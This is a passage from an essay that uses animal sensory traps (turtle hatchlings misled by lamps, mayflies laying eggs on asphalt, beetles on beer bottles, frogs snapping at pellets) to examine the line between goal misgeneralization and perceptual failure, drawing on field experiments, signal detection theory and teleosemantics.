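Lucas, Fritz and colleagues (1992), in *Seafinding By Hatchling Sea Turtles*, tested which cue green turtle and loggerhead hatchlings follow when brightness and silhouettes conflict. They used an arena where they could control the light, the silhouettes and the slope of the floor, and tethered each hatchling to a post in the centre so that it could crawl in any direction without leaving. The hatchlings crawled towards the brighter side when they had only a difference in brightness to go by. When there was a dark silhouette in one direction and a brightness difference in another, they crawled away from the silhouette and ignored the brightness.

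Blair Witherington's experiments with loggerheads, also from 1992, showed that a large enough difference in brightness can outweigh a pattern that hatchlings would otherwise crawl away from. One side of the hatchling's view had black and white stripes, which imitated the patterns of light and shadow on a dune, and the other side was evenly lit. When the striped side was twice as bright, hatchlings still tended to crawl away from it. When it was three times as bright, they had no common direction. At five times, most of them crawled towards the stripes.

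Hatchlings thus seem to weigh the cues by their strength. A second experiment by Witherington tested this on an east-facing beach as the moon set over the land. Loggerheads in clear cylinders crawled towards the sea, although the moon was behind them. When he covered the cylinders with wax paper, which let light through but blurred shapes, they crawled roughly towards the moon. However, hatchlings do not always need to see shapes, since loggerheads wearing wax-paper goggles in an earlier experiment still found the sea.

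The height of the horizon also affects whether artificial light disrupts sea-finding. In *Competitive interactions between artificial lighting and natural cues during seafinding*, Tuxbury and Salmon (2005) paired a light on the "land" side of an arena with a silhouette of a dune. The light disrupted the hatchlings' seaward crawl when the silhouette was low but not when it was high. In *Influence of horizon elevation on the sea-finding behaviour of hatchling flatback turtles*, Pendoley and Kamrowski (2015) found much the same on Barrow Island in Western Australia. They placed three types of industrial lamp either behind a high dune (horizon at 16 degrees) or in a low creek bed (2 degrees). At medium and high intensities, hatchlings headed for the sea significantly less well when the light was in the creek bed, for all three lamp types. At low intensity, this difference remained only for metal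 halide lamps.

These results suggest that a lamp outweighs the horizon cue. In *Ocean-finding in marine turtles*, Limpus and Kamrowski (2013) propose instead that bright lights near the beach hide the true horizon, so hatchlings crawl toward the lights, the only "horizon" they can make out. They conclude from observations at nests, releases on beaches and tests in a walled arena that hatchlings head for the lowest horizon and use brightness only to choose between equally low horizons. They also point out that some hatchlings fail to find the sea by day or on beaches with no artificial light, which a rule about horizons can explain.

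By Shah and colleagues' test, hatchlings that crawl toward a lamp are pursuing a wrong goal if they can still see the horizon but respond more strongly to the lamp, and failing to perceive if the lamp hides the horizon. Witherington's experiment with stripes is evidence for a wrong goal, because the hatchlings responded more to brightness than to a pattern they could presumably still see. But a bare lamp can dazzle hatchlings in a way that an evenly lit panel doesn't, so those close to a strong lamp may still lose sight of the horizon.

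### Straight tracks and circles

Witherington and colleagues call a hatchling "misoriented" if it heads away from the most direct path to the ocean, and "disoriented" if it has no steady direction, turning frequently and circling. *The Effect of Artificial Light on Orientation of Hatchling Loggerhead Sea Turtles* (2024) likewise contrasts distinct paths away from the ocean with aimless wandering in circles around the nest.

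Misorientation is typical when a lamp is some distance to one side, and the tracks often run along the beach towards it. Disorientation is more common beneath overhead lights, and also occurs where a lit part of the beach meets a shadow. A hatchling in the shadow heads for the bright sand, where it can see the lamp. It then turns towards the lamp, which takes it back into the shadow, and it may repeat this until it is exhausted.

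Florida's reports count both as "disorientation", so it is harder to say how often each happens. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent set of figures, covering 1,048 nests from which hatchlings emerged between 2018 and 2023. In 377 nests (36%), at least five hatchlings left tracks that showed disorientation in this broad sense. On average, 54% of the hatchlings from an affected nest went astray. Nests high on the beach had fewer such events than nests in the middle, although they were closer to the buildings. Something at the back of the beach may have blocked the lights or given these hatchlings a taller silhouette to crawl away from.

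The 2024 paper shows how researchers could separate the two patterns. Its researchers used an infrared camera to track hatchlings from 21 loggerhead nests in South Carolina. They measured how widely the tracks from each nest fanned out and how far they deviated from the seaward direction. If all the hatchlings from a nest crawled inland together, the fan would be narrow and the deviation large. The paper reports that lighting significantly affected crawl speed, and that hatchlings crawled faster in moonlight. In the example nests it plots, including one under heavy light pollution, the hatchlings kept to a common direction.

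Biologists use "misorientation" and "disorientation" to describe hatchlings' tracks, and each kind of track has more than one possible cause. The terms therefore can't simply be equated with goal misgeneralization and capability failure, although there are similarities. A misoriented hatchling crawls efficiently to the wrong place, and a disoriented one resembles Shah and colleagues' agent after they turned its view upside down.

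Witherington and colleagues say that loggerhead hatchlings frequently crawl straight to a lamp and then circle beneath it. The circling may show only that the hatchling has reached the lamp, and nothing inside the animal need have changed. A lamp five metres high is more than 30 degrees above the horizon once the hatchling is within about nine metres of its base. The lamp is then above the strip in which the hatchling compares brightness, and the sand around it is lit on all sides. A hatchling that follows the rule "go to the brightest part of the strip" therefore no longer gets a clear direction.

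The striped arena also shows how one mechanism can have very different results. As the striped side became brighter, the hatchlings went from a correct course to no common course and then to a wrong one. The middle result doesn't require any loss of ability, since two working responses may simply have cancelled out. (A lack of common direction also doesn't show that each hatchling circled, as they could have scattered along straight lines.)

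*Leatherback Sea Turtles Struggle to Find the Ocean on Moonless Nights*, from the Society for Integrative and Comparative Biology, describes an experiment in which researchers released leatherback and loggerhead hatchlings on a beach at full moon and at new moon. At full moon, nearly all of them went straight to the sea. At new moon, the loggerheads still did, but the leatherbacks often circled or went the wrong way. Leatherbacks are less sensitive to light, so this is a failure of perception. The leatherbacks still reach the sea eventually, and the researchers think circling lets them check their direction, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Study Finds Why Baby Leatherback Marine Turtles Can’t ‘See the Sea’*.

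A straight track can also result from failed perception. If Limpus and Kamrowski are right that lamps hide the horizon, a hatchling may crawl straight inland because it can't see the cue that would have turned it round.

### Two readings of a straight crawl inland

Suppose a hatchling crawls steadily inland towards a hotel. Its goal may be to reach the brightest low horizon, in which case it is pursuing that goal competently, and the goal leads it to the hotel. Or its goal may be to reach the sea, and it mistakes the hotel lights for the sea. This mistaken belief need only be an internal estimate of where the sea is.

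The way hatchlings combine cues gives some support to the false-belief reading. In Witherington's cylinders, they followed the moon only when they could not see shapes, the better cue. An animal that only wanted brightness should have gone to the moon in either case. To keep the view that hatchlings pursue brightness, one has to say that they seek a horizon that is bright, low and free of dune-like patterns, and that they discount red light. Each of these conditions helps to pick out the sea on a natural beach. "Go to the sea" is a shorter description of the goal, and it explains why the conditions belong together.

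But natural selection would explain equally well why hatchlings' responses lead them to the sea. Hatchlings whose responses took them to the water survived more often, so those responses would spread even if nothing in the hatchling represents the sea. A hatchling on its first crawl has also had no experience that could teach it what the sea is.

The readings differ more clearly in what the hatchling should do when it gets better evidence of where the sea is. A hatchling looking for the sea should correct its course when it meets the downward slope of the beach or touches the water, while one following a bright horizon should continue towards the lamp.

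Slope has little effect when there is light. In Lucas and colleagues' arena, both species crawled downhill under infrared light, which was effectively darkness to them, so they can sense slope. In visible light at night-time levels, loggerheads ignored the slope and green turtles responded to it less. This counts somewhat against the false-belief reading but doesn't rule it out, since a hatchling might treat slope as poor evidence whenever it can see.

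Contact with the sea is a stronger test, because a hatchling that is looking for the sea should stay once it gets there. Witherington and colleagues cite three reports, from 1947, 1960 and 1986, of hatchlings that instead left the surf and returned to land where there were lights nearby. However, nobody knows how long these hatchlings had been in the water, and one that had only touched the edge of a wave might not have noticed the sea.

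Hatchlings normally change their behaviour once they are swimming. *Orientation and open sea navigation in sea turtles* explains that they then steer mainly by the waves, which guide them offshore. They could be pursuing a single goal of reaching the open sea, using whichever cue is best at the time, or one reflex could be taking over from another. Their behaviour in calm water favours separate reflexes. Without waves, they swim in a direction set by their earlier crawl, and a long misdirected crawl makes them worse at swimming offshore. A hatchling that kept track of where the sea was should be able to discard the old heading once afloat.

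In an experiment with loggerheads, two hours of crawling towards a landward light left hatchlings less able to crawl to the sea afterwards. Neither reading predicts this, because once the light is gone, a hatchling should turn round whether it wants a bright horizon or the sea. The hatchlings might have been tired, or they might have kept their old heading. Either would be a capability failure, even though they had at first crawled competently in the wrong direction.

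In Pinellas County, 39% of the hatchlings that went astray eventually reached the water. If they turned back because they detected the sea, this would favour the false-belief reading. But they may have come within sight of a darker, lower horizon or reached the water by chance, and counting tracks that end at the waterline can't distinguish these possibilities. A more direct test would be to place hatchlings in shallow water while they are crawling towards a lamp, leave the lamp on, and record which ones turn back and after how long.

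On present evidence, a hatchling that crawls straight inland seems more likely to be competently pursuing a wrong goal than searching for the sea based on a false belief. It makes few of the corrections we would expect if it were searching for the sea. The case is stronger than for the moth because the hatchling's goal also fits its behaviour on dark beaches, where the same responses take it to the water. But if a lamp were so bright that the hatchling couldn't see the true horizon, the failure would be one of perception.

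Adult turtles may show that the response can improve. Females also use brightness to find their way back to the sea after laying their eggs, but lamps mislead them much less often than they mislead hatchlings on the same beaches. In Witherington's experiments on artificially lit beaches, only five females went astray, although these apparently spent much of the night searching for the ocean. The adults may have learned what the sea looks like from land. They may also do better because their eyes are higher above the sand, or because they crawled up from the water earlier the same night.

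## Mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt

A turtle hatchling behaves differently once it is swimming, so biologists can compare its behavior on the beach and at sea. But mayflies behave the same way over an asphalt road as they do over a stream. Males dance in swarms above the road and dip down to touch it. Females mate, fly back and forth close to the surface, land, and lay eggs that cannot survive there.

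*Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) reports observations of six mayfly species laying eggs on an asphalt road beside a mountain creek about 30 kilometres from Budapest. The road ran one to five metres from the water. A single egg packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and adults live so briefly that a female has little time to learn from a mistake.

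Entomologists had offered two explanations. One was that the road serves as a marker, a landmark that a swarm uses to hold its position. This could explain the swarming but not the egg-laying, because females normally lay only on water. The other was that wet roads shine like water, but the females near Budapest also laid on dry roads.

### How asphalt imitates water

Kriska and colleagues proposed that mayflies recognise water by the polarization of the light it reflects. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. In direct sunlight the vibrations point in random directions, while in polarized light they lie mostly along one line. Smooth, level surfaces such as water reflect horizontal vibrations better than vertical ones, so the glare from a pond is partly polarized horizontally. The degree of polarization runs from 0% for a random mixture to 100% for vibrations along a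 single line.

The reflected light is most strongly polarized at the Brewster angle. Measured from the vertical, this is the angle whose tangent equals the material's refractive index. It is about 53 degrees for water (index 1.33) and 57.5 degrees for asphalt (index 1.57). Near this angle, the light that bounces directly off either surface is almost completely polarized.

Asphalt absorbs the light it doesn't reflect, while in a shallow creek some of that light returns from the stones on the bottom. Refraction at the surface polarizes this returning light vertically, which cancels part of the horizontal polarization of the reflected light. Ripples also tilt the surface, so the direction of polarization varies from one patch to the next. A smooth, dark road can therefore give a stronger and more even cue than the creek. For an insect that relies on this cue, replacing a creek with a road is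 a distribution shift, although people can hardly see the polarization that makes the two alike.

### The choice experiments

Kriska and colleagues tested their idea in May and June of 1996 and 1997. They laid sheets of plastic, cloth and foil on the road, each one metre by two, and changed their positions at random. All the sheets were black, white or silvery, so colour could not guide the insects. The researchers then counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. They also measured the light that each surface reflected:

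| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% |
| Wet asphalt | 39 | 51% |
| Dry asphalt | 26 | 31% |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% |
| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% |
| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% |

In fourteen counts on one evening in May 1996, *Rhithrogena semicolorata* mayflies landed 530 times on the black plastic, 10 times on the white plastic and 4 times on the foil. At the peak, 166 mayflies landed on the small black square in half a minute. If they had been flying towards bright surfaces, the white plastic and the foil should have attracted the most.

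Darkness alone did not attract them either. In 24 counts on one evening in 1997, the black plastic had 651 landings and a matt black cloth of about the same brightness had 29. Most of the mayflies on the cloths and foil that evening were mating pairs that had dropped there by accident. A slightly shiny black cloth attracted relatively more mayflies in an earlier test, with 38 landings compared with 217 on the plastic. Kriska and colleagues infer that mayflies respond to a surface only if its degree of polarization is above a threshold, which lies between 9% and 15%.

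When they carried the plastic slowly and kept it level, the swarm followed. When they held it upright, which would make the reflected light vibrate vertically, no mayflies swarmed over it or followed it. They also netted mayflies above the plastic and released them elsewhere. Those released on another kind of surface flew back to the plastic, but those released on a second black sheet continued breeding there.

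Temperature can't explain these choices, because the test surfaces were equally warm. After the swarming ended, the mayflies roosted on all the test surfaces in similar numbers and did not try to lay eggs, so their preference for black plastic is limited to breeding. If they had a general liking for polarized light, they would have shown it when roosting too. Any goal we attribute to the mayfly therefore has to be about where to mate and lay eggs.

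The differences in these counts are too large to be accidental, but the counts are of landings, and one mayfly may land many times. More importantly, none of the test surfaces was water. Kriska and colleagues showed that mayflies prefer black plastic to asphalt, and they measured a more uniform polarization signal from the asphalt than from the creek, but they did not show that mayflies would choose the road over the creek. The road also attracted mayflies because it lay under open sky and stayed warm enough to prolong the swarming by about 15 minutes. By Robertson and Hutto's criteria, this is good evidence that mayflies accept a surface that kills their eggs, but weaker evidence that they prefer it to water.

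The Hungarian review *Vízirovarok polarizációérzékelése, poláros ökológiai csapdák* cites choice experiments from 1998 in which the sight of crude oil attracted dragonflies more than the sight of water did.

### Polarized light pollution

Horváth, Kriska and colleagues (2009), in *Polarized light pollution*, named the wider problem of artificial surfaces that imitate water in this way. Solar panels are an example. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, report that aquatic insects lay eggs on them, and that a grid of white lines across the panel eliminates the attraction. Anti-reflective coatings also help by reducing the polarization.

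Bridges can mislead mayflies that have already found the right stream. In *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light Pollution?*, Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017) studied *Ephemera danica*, whose females fly upstream after swarming over a creek. Where an asphalt road crosses the creek on a bridge, females can turn and fly along the road instead.

Lamps on bridges add a second false cue. They draw insects up from the river to the asphalt, which polarizes the lamplight, and the insects lay their eggs there. Robertson and Blumstein describe a remedy in which lamps at the base of the bridge keep the insects near the water, where they lay successfully. The insects still respond to lamps and polarized surfaces as they did before.

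### Stronger than the real thing

Kriska and colleagues suggest that asphalt can be a supernormal stimulus for mayflies, triggering their response more strongly than a creek does. The classic evidence for such stimuli comes from Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen's work on herring gulls in the 1940s. A herring gull has a yellow beak with a red patch near the tip, and its chicks beg for food by pecking at the patch. Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard gull heads to find out which features made them peck. In 1950, he and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at its end than at a parent's beak.

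*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that chicks pecked more at a black patch in the original data from an early experiment in which Tinbergen varied the patch's colour. Textbooks often cite this experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen had shown the red model more often than the others, and he later decided that this had distorted the result and adjusted his figures to correct for it. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recounts on a blog that ten Cate ended up with the old data sheets and that his students suggested repeating the experiment.

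When they showed the red model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had actually done, the chicks lost interest in it from seeing it so much, and red was not their favourite. When they showed all the models equally often, as Tinbergen later claimed to have done, the chicks preferred red. Tinbergen's correction was therefore roughly right, although he never ran the experiment that would have justified it.

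This replication supports the finding that the chicks prefer red, the natural colour of the patch. It did not test the striped rod, so it neither confirms nor weakens the claim that an artificial object can outdo a real beak.

The beetle that mates with beer bottles is a better-known example, but there is much less evidence for it. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in the two-page note *Beetles on the Bottle*, described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to copulate with "stubbies", squat brown bottles thrown from cars. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), Gwynne and Rentz found one beetle on a bottle, then three more bottles, two of which had beetles on them. They put four stubbies on open ground, and two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on his bottle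 while ants bit his genitals.

Female jewel beetles are large and golden brown, with a dimpled surface that reflects light much like the small bumps near the base of a beer bottle. Gwynne and Rentz only suggested that colour and these reflections attract males to the bottles. Their trial with four bottles can't separate the effects of colour, bumps and size, and it didn't test whether a male would choose a bottle over a female. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz called it "a serendipitous study". According to National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, the species of the beetles is still debated.

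A later account by Robertson and Blumstein adds that males ignored fertile females nearby and that the manufacturer ended the trap by removing the bumps. Another, from KUNC, also reports the redesign and says the bottles had noticeably affected the beetle population. Neither gives a source for the redesign, and observing a few males on a few bottles could not show an effect on a population.

KUNC says the first beetle "wanted to be there", and later says that males could not tell bottles from females. The first description implies a wrong goal and the second a failure to perceive, and the few observations fit both.

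### An invented animal with one cue

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, shows how an animal could accept a false object more often than the real one. Suppose an insect judges each surface by a single number, such as the strength of the polarization it senses, and lays its eggs if the number exceeds a threshold of 1. The number varies between encounters because of ripples, the angle of the light and noise in the insect's nerves. It averages 2 for water, 0 for ordinary ground and 2.5 for asphalt. For each surface, the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented, and asphalt's higher average assumes what Kriska and colleagues inferred about a creek.

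That threshold is one standard deviation below the average for water, and 84% of a bell curve lies above such a point, so the insect accepts water 84% of the time. It accepts ordinary ground 16% of the time and asphalt 93% of the time. Other thresholds give other results:

| Threshold | Accepts water | Accepts asphalt | Accepts ordinary ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 93% | 16% |
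| 2 | 50% | 69% | 2% |
| 3 | 16% | 31% | 0.1% |

No threshold makes the insect accept water more often than asphalt. The two bell curves have the same shape, but asphalt's is centered half a unit higher, so more of it lies above any threshold. Raising the threshold makes the comparison worse. The insect accepts asphalt about 1.1 times as often as water at a threshold of 1, and almost twice as often at 3.

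The insect would do slightly better if it accepted only values between 1 and 2.25, because it would then accept water 44% of the time and asphalt 33%. The cue therefore carries some information that distinguishes water from asphalt, but the insect can't use it because it prefers higher values without limit. That rule worked well before there were roads, when a ceiling at 2.25 would have made the insect reject about two-fifths of the water it met for almost no benefit. This may be why supernormal stimuli are possible: there was no selection for an upper limit on a response when nothing in the environment exceeded the real thing.

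In another kind of trap, moving the threshold does help. Take away the asphalt and let ordinary ground become more common, perhaps because people have drained the ponds. Let *r* be the number of patches of ground the insect meets for each patch of water, and let *k* be the cost of laying on ground divided by the benefit of laying on water. With these bell curves, a cue value of *x* is *e*^(2*x* − 2) times as likely to come from a patch of water as from a patch of ground. Laying pays when this ratio is greater than *r* times *k*, so the best threshold is

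1 + ½ ln(*rk*).

If ground and water are equally common and a mistake loses as much as a success gains, *r* and *k* are both 1 and the best threshold is 1. If ground becomes ten times as common as water, the best threshold rises to about 2.15. If insects kept the old threshold, nearly two-thirds of their layings would be on ground. With the new threshold, about a quarter would be, but the insects would also reject more than half of the water they met.

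### Thresholds, features and goals

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an animal can tell two things apart and where it sets its threshold for responding. Poor discrimination may not correspond to the capability failure from machine learning, nor a badly set threshold to the goal failure.

The example of the program that books Alice's flights gives some support to the first half of this match. Shah and colleagues count that program as incapable of a choice if it lacks the feature the choice depends on, because no setting of its weights would then produce that choice.

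The same argument applies to an insect that must choose between water, asphalt and ordinary ground. If polarization is its only feature, their average scores are 2, 2.5 and 0, each multiplied by the same weight. A positive weight ranks asphalt first, a negative weight ranks ordinary ground first, and a weight of zero makes all three tie. No weight ranks water above both alternatives, so the insect is incapable of choosing water by Shah and colleagues' test. Adding a ceiling on polarization would not count as a small adjustment either, because a single weight can favour high or low values but cannot favour a middle range.

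Suppose the insect also has a second feature, dryness, which is 0 for water and 1 for the other two. If the weights are 1 for polarization and −0.2 for dryness, asphalt scores 2.3 and water scores 2, so the insect still lays on the road. If the penalty for dryness is greater than 0.5, water ranks first. This insect is capable of choosing water, so its failure counts as goal misgeneralization. An observer could not distinguish it from the insect with one feature by watching it lay on the road.

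The second half of the match is less secure, because a threshold depends on expectations as well as values. In the formula, *r* describes what the world contains and *k* describes how much a mistake matters, and the threshold depends only on their product. An insect that lays too readily after the ponds have gone may have the right values but an outdated expectation of how much water there is, or it may expect the right amount of water but care too little about wasting eggs. Either error can produce the same threshold, and so the same behaviour on every surface. An outdated expectation is closer to a false belief, so only caring too little about wasted eggs is a wrong goal in the ordinary sense.

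Shah and colleagues also suggest that some errors by image classifiers, programs that only label pictures, can be viewed as goal misgeneralization. One such program learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf appeared with snow. It then labelled any animal pictured with snow as a wolf. Shah and colleagues describe its misgeneralized goal as detecting snow and its retained capability as detecting features in images. Most people would say that the program had failed to recognise a husky. By the same reasoning, a mayfly that lays eggs on asphalt has the goal of finding horizontally polarized light, and its mistake about what is water would count as a mistake about what to pursue.

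### What a mayfly might feel on landing

Shah and colleagues' definition could group real mayflies with either the insect that has one feature or the insect that has two, depending on what else mayflies can sense. They must be sensitive to temperature, since they stop swarming when the air falls below about 14 to 15°C. Warmth might therefore help them tell the road from the creek, because the air above the road was always warmer. But that air cooled from about 25°C to 16°C over an evening, while the air above the creek cooled from about 21°C to 14°C. The same temperature could mean the road late in the evening or the creek earlier on, so warmth alone would be a poor guide.

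Touch should be a better cue. Females touched the asphalt several times before laying eggs, and a dry road presumably feels different from water. Other aquatic insects sometimes land on a surface that looks right, find it unsuitable and leave, but Kriska and colleagues never saw their six species do this. They suggest that the polarized light may have been a strong enough cue to suppress signals from the other senses. If so, the mayfly has the information it needs but gives it too little weight, and this would be a goal failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

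But that is only a suggestion, and polarization is the only cue that the experiments have shown mayflies use to choose where to breed. If it is also the only cue available to them at that moment, giving it more or less weight would not save their eggs. The evidence so far therefore favours a capability failure, in which mayflies move competently but fail to recognise water.

Researchers could test touch fairly simply with two black trays, one dry and one holding a thin layer of water, that reflect light with the same polarization. If females that had touched both laid more often in the wet tray, they would be able to feel the difference and use it, so something about the road would have to override that sense when they lay on asphalt. If they laid equally in both, they might either not feel the difference or feel it and ignore it, and researchers would have to record from the nerves in their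 legs to find out which.

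## The frog that snaps at pellets

Researchers have recorded from the nerves of frogs and toads since the 1950s and can follow the signal most of the way from the eye to the tongue. But these recordings haven't settled whether a frog that snaps at a pellet misperceives it.

Frogs catch small moving animals. A lead pellet flicked past a frog looks enough like a fly that the frog snaps at it. This is a laboratory trick rather than an evolutionary trap, but the frog's mistake has the same form as the mayfly's.

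Philosophers have argued about this frog since the 1980s, because whether it misperceives the pellet seems to depend on what the signal from its eye means. If the signal means "food", it is false when the frog sees a pellet, and the frog has misperceived. If it means "small, dark, moving thing", it is true, and the frog has perceived the pellet correctly but responded to a proxy for food.

### What the frog's eye picks out

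A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at almost any moving object of the right size. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) looked for the source of this behaviour in the optic nerve. They placed a metal hemisphere 14 inches across in front of a frog's eye and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects around on the inside, while recording from single nerve fibres with an electrode.

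They found four main kinds of fibre. One kind responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges, and one to dimming. The fourth kind, which they called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects with curved outlines. Each convexity detector covers a small patch of the frog's view. It fires when a dark object about three degrees wide or less moves into the patch, and keeps firing if the object stops there. It does not fire when the lights come on or when a long straight edge goes by. When the researchers moved a dark square slightly wider than the patch across it, the fibre responded well if a corner entered first but did not respond if an edge did.

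In another test, they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. Using that name means taking a side in the later dispute. Their experiments showed which shapes and movements make the fibres fire, but none compared an edible object with an inedible one that looked the same.

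### Worms and anti-worms

Work on the common toad showed that the eye alone cannot recognise prey. Ewert, Borchers and Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, moved black stripes around a toad at a distance of seven centimetres. They started with a square 2.5 millimetres across and lengthened one side by up to ten times. A stripe moving lengthwise resembles a crawling worm, while the same stripe moving broadside on is called an "anti-worm".

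The researchers counted how often each of 20 toads turned towards the stripe. Toads preferred worms, and the longer an anti-worm was, the less they responded to it. The two stripes have the same size, darkness and speed, so a toad must also take into account how an object's shape relates to the direction it moves.

The researchers then compared these results with the firing of six classes of nerve cell in paralysed toads. A correlation of 1 means that a cell's response rises and falls with the length of the stripe exactly as the toad's behaviour does:

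| Cell class | Location | Worms | Anti-worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | Thalamus and pretectum | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) | Optic tectum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) | Optic tectum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The figures for worms don't separate the classes of cell at all, and each comparison used only five stripe lengths. The figures for anti-worms are more informative. R2 cells, the toad's counterpart of the frog's convexity detectors, match the behaviour fairly well, but the best match comes from T5(2) cells, which are in the optic tectum, the main visual area of the toad's midbrain. Ewert and colleagues call T5(2) cells selective for worms but not specific to them, because they also respond to other shapes, such as squares.

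A correlation can't show that these cells drive the behaviour, but later experiments give better evidence. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes recordings from freely moving toads. When a worm-like stripe appeared, a T5(2) cell's firing rose sharply, and the toad turned towards the stripe shortly after the peak. An anti-worm produced one or two impulses, and the toad sat still. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells made toads hunt with no prey in view.

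The cells are selective because the pretectal thalamus, a nearby region, inhibits them when an object is wide across its direction of movement. After the researchers destroyed this region, the same cells responded strongly to anti-worms too. The toads then treated every moving object as prey and no longer fled from threats.

These results correct the idea that the eye contains a bug detector. Ewert credits Otto-Joachim Grüsser and Ursula Grüsser-Cornehls with refuting it through detailed measurements of the retinal cells. Those cells pass on partly processed information, which the brain combines to classify an object as prey. The classification also depends on the toad's state. Toads are much less ready to hunt in the mating season, and sometimes they are inattentive and their T5(2) cells respond only weakly to a worm.

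Frogs and toads also differ, which philosophers tend to obscure by writing about "the frog". The preference for worms over anti-worms is strongest in the common toad and weakest in water frogs. Lettvin and colleagues said their interpretation applied only to the frog.

One of these experiments produced a clear capability failure. A toad snaps at the front end of a black stripe crossing a white background, which is a good way to catch a worm. If the stripe is white and the background black, the toad snaps at the back end and usually misses. According to Ewert, the toad aims at the place where the view gets darker, which is the front of a black stripe but the back of a white one. The frog has no such trouble with the pellet, which it can aim at as accurately as it aims at a fly.

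### Dretske and the possibility of error

A signal that couldn't be wrong would not represent anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is false when the day is not sunny. This is a problem for the simple view that a signal means whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's signal, so on that view it means "fly or pellet" and can never be wrong. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the same encyclopedia, credits a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor with the best-known version of this difficulty, the disjunction problem.

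Fred Dretske tried to solve this problem by appealing to function. A fuel gauge's function is to indicate fuel, so it can give a false reading when it sticks. Similarly, in the philosopher Stephen Stich's summary of Dretske's theory, an internal state represents something if its function is to indicate that thing.

Dretske's example was a bacterium that dies in oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that line it up with the Earth's magnetic field, and in the northern hemisphere this sends it downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface. Feser (2010) explains that, on this theory, if the function of the magnets is to indicate oxygen-free water, they misrepresent when someone holds a bar magnet nearby. But their function could equally be to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. In that case, their reading is still accurate beside the bar magnet, and the bacterium dies because it follows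 that reading.

Dretske accepted that function is indeterminate in such simple organisms and looked to learning for an answer. If an animal learns to act on an internal state because that state indicates food, the state acquires the function of indicating food during the animal's lifetime. An animal that can keep learning new signs of food also has no fixed list of stimuli that the state could mean instead.

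Toads can learn in this way to some extent. Toads that Ewert's group fed by hand became less selective about shape, and their inborn preference for worms returned after the researchers inactivated a brain region involved in learning. On Dretske's theory, a hand-fed toad's signal might therefore have a definite meaning. But the hand appeared with prey that was itself small and moving, so the toad may have learned to associate hands with food or with small moving things.

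Another objection is that a detector can be useful without being reliable. As with the insect's threshold for laying eggs, many mistakes may be worth making if each does little harm. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation in terms of correlation and function fails, although he thinks it points towards a better theory.

### Millikan and the user of the signal

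Ruth Millikan's theory does not require the signal to be reliable. She distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, which is whatever uses it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at a second and look down at a third. These responses would help a monkey survive a leopard, an eagle and a snake, so the calls mean "leopard", "eagle" and "snake". A call's meaning thus depends on how listeners act on it, regardless of what made the caller produce it.

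In the frog, the producer is the visual system, and the consumer is the machinery that snaps, swallows and digests. The consumer's job is to feed the frog. Millikan asks what had to be true in the past when the signal helped it do that job. There had to be food in front of the frog, because being small and dark does not make an object nourishing. She concludes that the signal means "frog food here" and that it is false when a pellet causes it.

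The signal's meaning does not depend on how often it was false. DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, stresses that the conditions that fix a signal's meaning can't be the statistically normal ones. If most things ancestral frogs snapped at had been bits of leaf, the signal would still mean food, because only the snaps that caught food explain why frogs have the detector.

Peter Schulte proposes to test theories of this sort against biology. In *How Frogs See the World*, he asks which meaning fits the best scientific explanation of the animal's behaviour, and argues that Millikan's theory gives the wrong one. The theory leaves out being small, dark and moving, which the explanation needs, and includes being frog food, which is unnecessary. A biologist has to mention movement to explain why a frog snaps at a pellet and ignores a dead fly, since food value would predict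 that it snaps at the fly and ignores the pellet.

Millikan's best reply is that such explanations describe *how* a frog finds food, and so presuppose that food is what it finds. Ewert calls the T5(2) cells "prey-detectors", but his use of the word "prey" doesn't help her show that the cells represent food. He defines prey by the shapes that toads try to catch, and these include a cardboard worm.

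### Neander and the working of the detector

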